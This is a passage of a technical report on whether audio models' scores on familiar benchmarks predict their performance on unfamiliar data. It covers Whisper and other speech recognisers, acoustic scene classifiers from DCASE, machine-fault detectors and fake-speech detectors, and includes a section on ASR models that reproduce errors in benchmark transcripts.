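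Relative robustness is harder to establish from the same plot. Measuring it requires comparing one model with and without an intervention, but the LibriSpeech models differ from OLMoASR in architecture as well as training data. A later experiment by Ngo and colleagues comes closer to that comparison. They trained their own 244-million-parameter design on 113,000 hours of English from academic datasets, for one, two and four passes, and compared it with the same design trained on an equal amount of internet audio. The academic datasets overlap with most of the usual benchmarks, so the researchers tested only on CHiME-6 and CORAAL, where the internet-trained versions had lower WERs.

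The baseline in that plot is three models that differ only in the number of passes. They are too similar to determine a line well, and this plot also has no printed fit. The comparison is still informative because it changes the data and holds the architecture fixed. Earlier models from the project that built the academic mix show the same pattern. The "small" one has a lower WER than OLMoASR's small model on test-clean (2.5% against 3.0%) but a higher WER on telephone conversations (17.4% against 13.2%) and on Fleurs, a set of read sentences (10.3% against 5.0%).

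All these comparisons show that WER on LibriSpeech can't rank models with different training data for use on other speech. Two such models with identical LibriSpeech scores can differ by a factor of two in WER on other speech. Similarly, vision researchers found that models trained on web images fall on separate lines when accuracy on unfamiliar data is plotted against accuracy on familiar data.

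### Lines within one family

Models that share most of their training data behave more like the image classifiers. The clearest example is the Whisper family, of which Ngo and colleagues list eight versions.

| Whisper version | LibriSpeech test-clean | CHiME-6 | Average of 13 other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiny.en | 5.6% | 41.3% | 21.3% |
| base.en | 4.2% | 36.4% | 17.8% |
| small.en | 3.1% | 27.6% | 14.5% |
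| medium.en | 3.1% | 25.3% | 13.2% |
| large-v1 | 2.7% | 25.6% | 12.9% |
| large-v2 | 2.7% | 25.5% | 12.8% |
| large-v3 | 2.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| large-v3-turbo | 2.2% | 27.3% | 12.9% |

Ngo and colleagues don't fit these numbers. A least-squares line through the first two columns gives

CHiME-6 WER ≈ 14.6 + 4.65 × LibriSpeech WER,

in percentage points, with an R² of 0.84 and a typical miss of about 2.6 points. For tiny.en it predicts 40.6%, and the true figure is 41.3%. For large-v3 it predicts 23.9%, and the true figure is 26.8%. On logit axes R² falls to 0.73.

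The two smallest models produce nearly all of this correlation. Among the other six, R² is 0.10 and the slope is slightly negative. From large-v2 to large-v3, the error on test-clean fell by a quarter while the error on CHiME-6 rose from 25.5% to 26.8%. Both versions have error rates near 2% on the test-clean audiobooks, so a few dozen words or a difference in spelling can determine which scores better. Test-clean error is therefore useful for comparing a tiny model with a medium one, but not for choosing between two large ones.

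Replacing CHiME-6 with the mean over the 13 other test sets also raises R², from 0.84 to 0.94 overall and from 0.10 to about 0.5 among the six larger models. Each test set has its own quirks, such as its vocabulary or way of writing numbers, and these partly cancel in an average.

The Whisper models differ somewhat in training, since the "en" versions were trained only on English and large-v2 was trained two and a half times as long as the first large model. Ngo and colleagues trained the six OLMoASR models with one recipe, and these give a similar R² of 0.79 between test-clean and CHiME-6. The ranking still differs between the two benchmarks, as the medium model has a higher error rate than the small one on test-clean (3.5% against 3.0%) but a lower one on CHiME-6 (28.5% against 30.6%).

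Results for German look similar. *ASR in German* (Wirth and Peinl, 2022) tested six public models on 14 datasets. NVIDIA had trained four of the models on the same three collections, including the German part of Common Voice. Of these four, a Conformer-Transducer had the lowest WER on Common Voice and also the lowest average WER on the 11 datasets outside the training collections. The other three were within about 0.7 points of each other on that average, and their order on Common Voice did not predict their order on the average. Across all six models, R² between the Common Voice WER and this average is 0.96, because the two models trained on less German speech are much worse on both.

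The pattern does not hold for one of the 11 datasets, in which a single speaker reads short voice assistant prompts very clearly. QuartzNet, the smallest of the six models, had the lowest WER on this dataset, at 5.95%, and the highest on every other. The correlation between results on Common Voice and on this dataset is slightly negative, with an R² of 0.17. Choosing a model for unfamiliar speech by testing on this dataset alone would have meant choosing the worst model overall.

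Among models with shared training data, a large difference in error rate on a familiar benchmark usually carries over to other speech. The evidence is best for averages over many test sets. Each fit uses only six, eight or 11 models, compared with more than a thousand for some image benchmarks. Differences of a few tenths of a point on test-clean are not useful for predicting error rates on other speech.

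### Benchmarks made of distortions

Natural datasets mix many kinds of difficulty, so we can't tell from a bad score on Common Voice whether the accents or the microphones caused it. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) applies 114 kinds and strengths of distortion to clean speech, including recorded noise, echoes, changes of pitch and speed, and deliberate attacks. It also includes recordings of accented speech, meetings and dinner parties.

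They measure robustness by the rise in WER from clean to distorted speech. Before averaging over scenarios, they divide each figure by an estimate of how much the distortion lowered the sound quality, which they get from programs that imitate human ratings. Errors on a mildly distorted recording therefore count for more than errors on a badly distorted one.

Whisper large-v2 is the most robust English model on this measure, with a normalised rise of 13.0, but it ranked tenth on the Open ASR Leaderboard, which publicly ranks models by average WER over several real-world datasets. NVIDIA's Canary, which topped that leaderboard, came fifth on the robustness measure, with 17.5. It had trouble with echoes and with changes of speed and pitch. These results limit the case for averaging over public datasets, because an average predicts performance on speech that resembles the datasets in it, and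 few benchmarks contain sped-up voices or film effects.

Shah and colleagues also report that more accurate models tend to be more robust, though much less so against deliberate attacks. They don't give a correlation, but for the nine English models whose scores they list, R² between the clean WER and the normalised rise is 0.56. Part of this relation follows from the measure, which is built on the plain gap, and that gap can narrow as clean WER falls. On the line fitted above to the Whisper family, a model that improves from 4% to 3% on clean speech also narrows its gap to CHiME-6 by 3.65 points.

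Because WER has no upper limit, one very bad result can also dominate an average. On accented Spanish, Canary's WER rose by 205 points, which the normalisation turned into a score of 700. This gave Canary an average of 120.3 over seven kinds of distortion, the worst of six Spanish models. Without the accent score, its average is 23.7, second behind Whisper. A developer would want to know about the accent failure, but the average gives the false impression that Canary handles every kind of distortion badly.

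The journal article *Speech recognition in adverse conditions* (Katkov, Liotta and Vietti, 2026) compares artificial and natural difficulties. The researchers tested several Whisper versions, QuartzNet and Conformer models on Common Voice recordings in English, Italian and German. They added white noise, shifted the pitch, stretched the speech in time, and mixed in real recordings of offices, cafés and traffic at a range of SNRs. They also computed how much of the speech remains audible in each kind of noise, which helps distinguish errors caused by the model from errors caused by inaudible speech.

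Larger models were generally more robust but still vulnerable to changes in timing and spectrum. This agrees with Shah and colleagues, who found that size helped more than the amount of training data. The models were more stable on Italian and German than on English, which Katkov and colleagues suggest may be because Italian and German spelling is more regular. If so, some of the errors that noise adds in English are misspellings, which WER counts like any other mistake. Larger models also tend to be more accurate on clean speech, so the finding about size could be another case where lower WER on clean speech predicts lower WER in noise. Plotting each model's clean WER against its WER in white noise and in café noise would test this.

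### Models that have learned the benchmark

All of these fits assume that WER on a public test set measures how well a system transcribes speech, which is doubtful for some recent systems. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) uses the term "benchmark optimization" for improving a score by fitting arbitrary features of the test data instead of learning to recognise speech. The most detailed evidence comes from *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), a preprint from the voice AI company Hume. Hume's summary of the research, Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird's *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, describes tests of 11 widely used open models. Hume worked with Hugging Face, and the scripts are public, but Hume promotes its own benchmark in the same post, so independent replication would be valuable.

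One test uses mistakes in the reference transcripts of VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches. Lebryk and colleagues ran several models chosen for staying close to the sounds in the audio, flagged clips where all of them disagreed with the reference, and compared a sample of the flagged clips with human annotations. About 40% of the clips they analysed had a likely mistake, affecting roughly 3% of the reference words. A system that transcribes the audio faithfully will disagree with the reference at these points, but several of the highest-scoring systems reproduced the mistakes 18% to 30% of the time. The models with the lowest WER on VoxPopuli were the most likely to reproduce them.

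In one clip a speaker says "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference transcript omits the thanks. Six of the 11 models omitted them too. Five still did when a synthetic copy of the speaker's voice spoke the sentence. One did with the synthetic voice of a parliamentarian recorded after the models were trained, and none did with a generic voice. The models could evidently transcribe the words, and something in the sound of the original recording seems to have led them to reproduce the benchmark's transcript.

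Another test silences a number in the recording and checks whether the model writes it anyway. On LibriSpeech, some of the strongest models recovered the missing number in roughly 30% to 40% of cases. They could have guessed some of these numbers from context, though that is less likely in one clip, where a model supplied the silenced year in "2011 draft budget". Better evidence that guessing doesn't explain all of the results is that several models recovered fewer numbers in newly collected recordings of the same kind.

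The third test concerns different spellings that sound the same. VoxPopuli has "Mr" where LibriSpeech has "Mister", and some models used the form that matched the dataset about 90% of the time. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* treats this as a milder fault than reproducing wrong or silenced words. A model can learn a dataset's spelling from its training portion without having seen the test clips. Matching the spelling still matters when comparing results across benchmarks, because it lowers the WER without improving speech recognition.

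If the copying rate applied evenly to all the faulty words, a model that reproduced 18% to 30% of them would lower its WER on VoxPopuli by about 0.5 to 0.9 points. The two NVIDIA models in the earlier table are 0.7 points apart on that dataset, at 6.7% and 6.0%, so a difference of this size could change which of two close models ranks higher.

Tuning a model to a benchmark affects a scatter plot differently depending on which axis shows that benchmark. If it is the familiar test, the tuned model looks more accurate than it is, so its errors elsewhere look surprisingly high and its effective robustness is underestimated. If developers have tuned to the benchmarks on both axes, the scores improve together, and the points can form a neat line that would not hold for new speech.

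Lebryk and colleagues recommend test sets that differ from the training data in date or speaker, rather than random splits of one collection. They made such sets from recent parliamentary recordings and from recordings by newly active LibriVox readers. Scoring the 11 models on the old and new recordings from each source would show how well a low WER on LibriSpeech or VoxPopuli predicts a low WER on new speech of the same kind.

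## What is known for sound classification and fake-speech detection?

Outside speech recognition, a few competitions and leaderboards score many audio systems on both familiar and unfamiliar recordings. The organisers rarely relate the two sets of scores, so every R² and r below was calculated for this report from their tables. The scores are fairly strongly correlated for some shifts and uncorrelated for others.

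### New microphones in scene classification

Acoustic scene classification means identifying the kind of place a recording comes from. Teams in DCASE (2025), a challenge in recognising everyday sounds, entered 31 small networks that sort clips into ten kinds of place, such as airports, buses and parks. The organisers added a baseline. The test clips came from six recording devices that also appear in the training data and five that don't. The table shows selected results.

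| Entry | Known devices | Unknown devices |
|---|---|---|
| Karasin_JKU 4 (the winner) | 64.1% | 56.2% |
| Zhang_AITHU-SJTU 3 | 60.8% | 56.2% |
| Zhou_XJTLU 1 | 60.0% | 46.6% |
| Ramezanee_SUT 3 | 59.8% | 54.1% |
| Organisers' baseline | 55.4% | 49.0% |
| Ramezanee_SUT 1 | 54.8% | 54.1% |
| Han_CSU 3 | 33.2% | 31.4% |

Across all 32 entries, R² is 0.95, similar to results from vision. But nearly all of that correlation comes from four entries by one team, Han_CSU. They scored 25% to 33% on known devices after scoring 51% to 55% on the development data, so something probably went wrong with them. Among the other 28 entries, R² is 0.27, and a typical entry is about two points from the fitted line. If both scores follow bell curves, then for any two entries, the one that does better on known devices also does better on unknown devices about two times in three. The winner had the highest accuracy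 on known devices and tied for the highest on unknown devices, so choosing the top entry by accuracy on known devices would still have worked.

The competition's rules weaken the relation between accuracy on known devices and accuracy on unknown ones. DCASE's *Low-Complexity Acoustic Scene Classification with Device Information* (2025) explains that systems are told which device recorded each clip and that teams may use a separate model for each known device. The three Ramezanee_SUT entries have identical scores on every unknown device but range from 54.8% to 59.8% on known ones. They almost certainly share one general model for unknown devices and differ only in their models for known ones, so their two accuracies come from different models. Dropping these three entries raises R² to 0.45. Dropping Zhou_XJTLU as well raises it to 0.66, but the only reason to drop that entry is its poor result.

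The same clips also allow a comparison between cities in the training data and cities outside it. For the 28 entries without Han_CSU, R² is about 0.85 and average accuracy falls by only one point, compared with more than six points for new devices. So a new city barely changes the ranking of these systems, unlike a new microphone, which changes it considerably.

This makes sense, because a park in one city sounds much like a park in another, whereas a microphone filters every sound it records. A network that relies on how loud a particular band is will lose more accuracy than one that relies on how the sound changes over time. Many teams imitated other microphones by randomly altering the frequency balance of their training clips, but this didn't protect them equally against every device. On the unknown device D, the winner scored 47.5%, the same as the baseline, though it was nine points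 ahead on average over the other four.

### Faults in machines

In one task of the 2026 challenge, the ranking of systems on familiar data did not carry over to unfamiliar data at all (DCASE, 2026). Systems had to detect faults in machines such as sanders and sewing machines after training only on recordings of normal operation. Most of these recordings came from one set of conditions, the source domain. The target domain has different operating conditions or background noise, and few of the training recordings came from it, so it is unfamiliar but not completely new.

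The score is the AUC (or AUROC), which here measures how well a system ranks faulty clips above normal ones. Guessing gives 50%. The results table gives an average AUC over five machines for each domain. Across the best entry from each of 52 teams, plus the baseline, there is almost no correlation between AUCs in the two domains (r = 0.06). The entry with the highest AUC in the source domain (74.8%) had 52.4% in the target domain, and the entry with the highest AUC in the target domain (73.9%) had 56.0% in the source domain. The overall winner did well in both, with 73.8% and 72.8%.

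For one machine, a toy drone, the correlation is negative (r = −0.57). Several systems had an AUC between 70% and 80% for the drone in the source domain but below 30% in the target domain, where they usually gave normal recordings higher anomaly scores than faulty ones. They probably treated the change in conditions as a fault. A system can be corrected for this, but its AUC in the source domain falls. For example, the team Yang_XJU entered one version with an AUC of 73.1% in the source domain and 48.9% in the target domain, and another with 59.7% and 62.6%.

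Scene classifiers train on labelled examples of every class, but fault detectors train without any examples of faults. They can therefore detect a fault only as a deviation from their training data. A new background also deviates from that data, and the data contains nothing from which a detector could learn to ignore it.

### Fake speech and the In-the-Wild recordings

A fake-speech detector decides whether a clip is a recording of a person or synthesised speech. Researchers usually report its equal error rate (EER), which is the share of genuine clips it rejects when its threshold is set so that it accepts the same share of fakes. A lower EER is better, and random guessing gives 50%.

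Most detectors are trained on ASVspoof 2019, a collection built on studio recordings of professional speakers. In *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022) trained twelve architectures on it, using several input features and either whole recordings or four-second excerpts. They tested them on ASVspoof's own test set and on In-the-Wild, their collection of 37.9 hours of audio from the internet. In-the-Wild contains the voices of 58 politicians and celebrities, and its fakes come from videos openly presented as fake. Each figure in the table is an average over three training runs.

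| Detector | Input | EER, ASVspoof 2019 | EER, In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawGAT-ST | Waveform, whole | 1.2% | 37.2% |
| RawNet2 | Waveform, 4 seconds | 4.4% | 33.9% |
| ResNet18 | Log spectrogram, whole | 7.4% | 80.2% |
| Transformer | Constant-Q spectrogram, whole | 7.5% | 43.8% |
| MesoInception | Log spectrogram, whole | 10.0% | 37.4% |
| LCNN | Log spectrogram, 4 seconds | 22.3% | 91.1% |

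Across 55 combinations of detector, input and length, the R² between error rates on ASVspoof, the familiar test, and error rates on internet recordings is 0.24. It falls to 0.12 without five combinations, all working directly on the waveform, that have by far the lowest errors on ASVspoof and fairly low errors on the internet recordings. ResNet18 and the Transformer have about the same error rate on ASVspoof but differ by 36 points on the internet recordings.

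Of the 55 combinations, 43 have an EER above 50% on the internet recordings. Müller and colleagues describe some models as no better than guessing, but many are far worse. A detector with an EER of 91.1% separates genuine from fake recordings well but labels them in reverse, so swapping its answers would bring the EER down to 8.9%. Nobody could know to swap them without labelled data, so this has no practical use, but it suggests that some clue that marked a recording as fake in the studio data marks it as genuine on the internet. Similar reversed shortcuts in vision distort or remove the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data.

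More training data of the same kind barely helped. Müller and colleagues retrained RawNet2, their best detector on the internet recordings, with the ASVspoof test set added to its training data, and its EER on those recordings fell only from 33.9% to 33.1%. On image benchmarks such as CIFAR-10.2, by contrast, extra familiar data raises a model's accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data, along the same linear trend.

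### What a new synthesiser takes away

A microphone alters a park's sounds in a recording but doesn't remove them. Fake-speech detectors rely on traces left by the synthesiser, such as slight irregularities in pitch or a buzz at high frequencies. A newer synthesiser may not leave those traces, and then the detector can't use them to identify the fake, however well it learned the old ones.

A new synthesiser alone doesn't necessarily make detection fail. The best detectors had an EER of about 1% on ASVspoof's studio test set, even though it contains fakes from synthesisers that are absent from the training set. The internet recordings differ in their synthesisers, rooms, microphones and compression, so results on them don't show which change raised the error rate.

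Two later experiments separate the causes to some extent. Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Speech DF Arena*, added simulated room echoes to LibriSeVoc, a collection whose fakes come from neural vocoders (the part of a synthesiser that generates the waveform). This raised the EER of one of the best public detectors from 2.0% to 21.4%, although the synthesisers stayed the same. *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) paired fakes from 164 synthesisers with several kinds of genuine speech. Detectors did well on datasets from 2022 or earlier and much worse on most of those from 2024. On the synthesisers that were hardest to detect, every detector had an error rate above 30%. Changes in room acoustics and in synthesisers therefore both matter, and a detector that has done well on every older dataset may still fail on speech from newer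 synthesisers.

### Eleven detectors with the same training data

*Speech DF Arena* is also the best source for checking whether recent detectors show a linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. Dowerah and colleagues tested 12 public and 3 commercial detectors on 14 datasets. Eleven of the public detectors had trained on ASVspoof 2019, so that dataset is the familiar test for them.

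| Detector | Parameters (millions) | EER, ASVspoof 2019 | EER, In-the-Wild | Average EER, 14 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nes2NetX | 318 | 0.12% | 7.8% | 16.1% |
| TCM | 319 | 0.18% | 7.8% | 15.8% |
| Wav2Vec2-AASIST | 318 | 0.22% | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| XLSR+SLS | 340 | 0.23% | 7.5% | 13.8% |
| XLSR-Mamba | 319 | 0.42% | 6.7% | 14.2% |
| WavLM-ECAPA | 102 | 0.76% | 34.6% | 28.7% |
| AASIST | 0.3 | 0.82% | 43.0% | 34.5% |
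| HuBERT-ECAPA | 102 | 1.05% | 38.7% | 33.2% |
| RawGAT-ST | 0.4 | 1.06% | 52.5% | 34.9% |
| RawNet2 | 18 | 4.59% | 49.0% | 35.8% |
| Wav2Vec2-ECAPA | 324 | 29.69% | 30.7% | 38.6% |

The rank correlation between models' results on ASVspoof 2019 and In-the-Wild is 0.70, so the ranking is partly preserved. A straight line fits badly, with an R² of 0.03 on ordinary axes and 0.41 on logit axes, mainly because of Wav2Vec2-ECAPA, which performs poorly on both tests.

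The five detectors with an error below 0.5% on the familiar test, ASVspoof 2019, have errors of 7% to 11% on the internet recordings, and the other six have errors of 31% or more. The familiar test separates these two groups correctly, but by only a third of a percentage point (0.42% versus 0.76%). It doesn't predict performance within the better group, where XLSR-Mamba has the highest error on ASVspoof 2019 and the lowest on the internet recordings. *DetectZoo* (2026) tested six other detectors on 1,000 clips from ASVspoof 2019 and found an AUC above 0.978 for all of them, so the benchmark has little room left to distinguish detectors.

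The five better detectors all build on large networks pretrained on other speech data. This fits the HuBERT results for spoken commands, where the pretraining audio probably explained most of the gain on new speakers. *A robust audio deepfake detection system via multi-view feature* (2024), which compared input features earlier, also found HuBERT to be the best single input on the internet recordings, with an EER of 27.5%, while every hand-designed feature was above 50%. Pretraining isn't enough, though, since Wav2Vec2-ECAPA is as large as the five and did badly even on the familiar test.

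Two versions of the same model can have similar error on familiar data but very different error on unfamiliar data. Both studies tested RawNet2 trained on ASVspoof 2019 with four-second inputs. Its error on familiar data was 4.4% in one study and 4.6% in the other, but its error on the internet recordings was 33.9% and 49.0%, respectively. The two versions come from different implementations, so the 15-point difference probably comes from training details that have little effect on familiar error. The cancer-slide classifiers in vision behaved the same way.

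Dowerah and colleagues also measured how strongly detectors' error on each of the 14 datasets correlates with their average error across all 14. The correlation was strongest for LibriSeVoc and ASVspoof 2024, and among the weakest for ASVspoof 2019, the usual training set. As with transcription, the benchmark that developers know best poorly predicts results elsewhere. Each dataset contributes a fourteenth of the average, which slightly inflates all of these correlations but hardly changes their order.

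### A threshold that doesn't carry over

Even if EER on familiar data perfectly predicted EER on unfamiliar data, it would not show whether one threshold works for both. *AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit for testing detectors, points out that the EER uses a different threshold for each test set, chosen using the labels. A bank that screens phone calls has to fix one threshold in advance. Dowerah and colleagues therefore also report a pooled EER, which uses a single threshold for the clips from all 14 datasets. It is 20.1% for XLSR-Mamba, compared with an average of 14.2% over the separate datasets, and 11.3% for a commercial detector from Syntra, compared with 5.8%. These detectors can tell real from fake within each dataset, but their scores shift from one dataset to the next.

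Pooled EERs have since fallen a long way. The best detector in the 2025 study, a commercial one from Whispeak, had a pooled EER of 3.0%. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) reports 1.45% on the same leaderboard, just ahead of a commercial system at 1.59%. These results give little evidence about the line, because the leaderboard has no test set that is familiar to all of these systems, as ASVspoof 2019 is to the eleven above. Developers may also have trained on data that resemble the 14 test sets. Dowerah and colleagues were concerned enough about leakage to plan future test sets without public labels. For now, a detector's place on the leaderboard is better evidence of how well it detects speech from the synthesisers of the past few years than from future ones.
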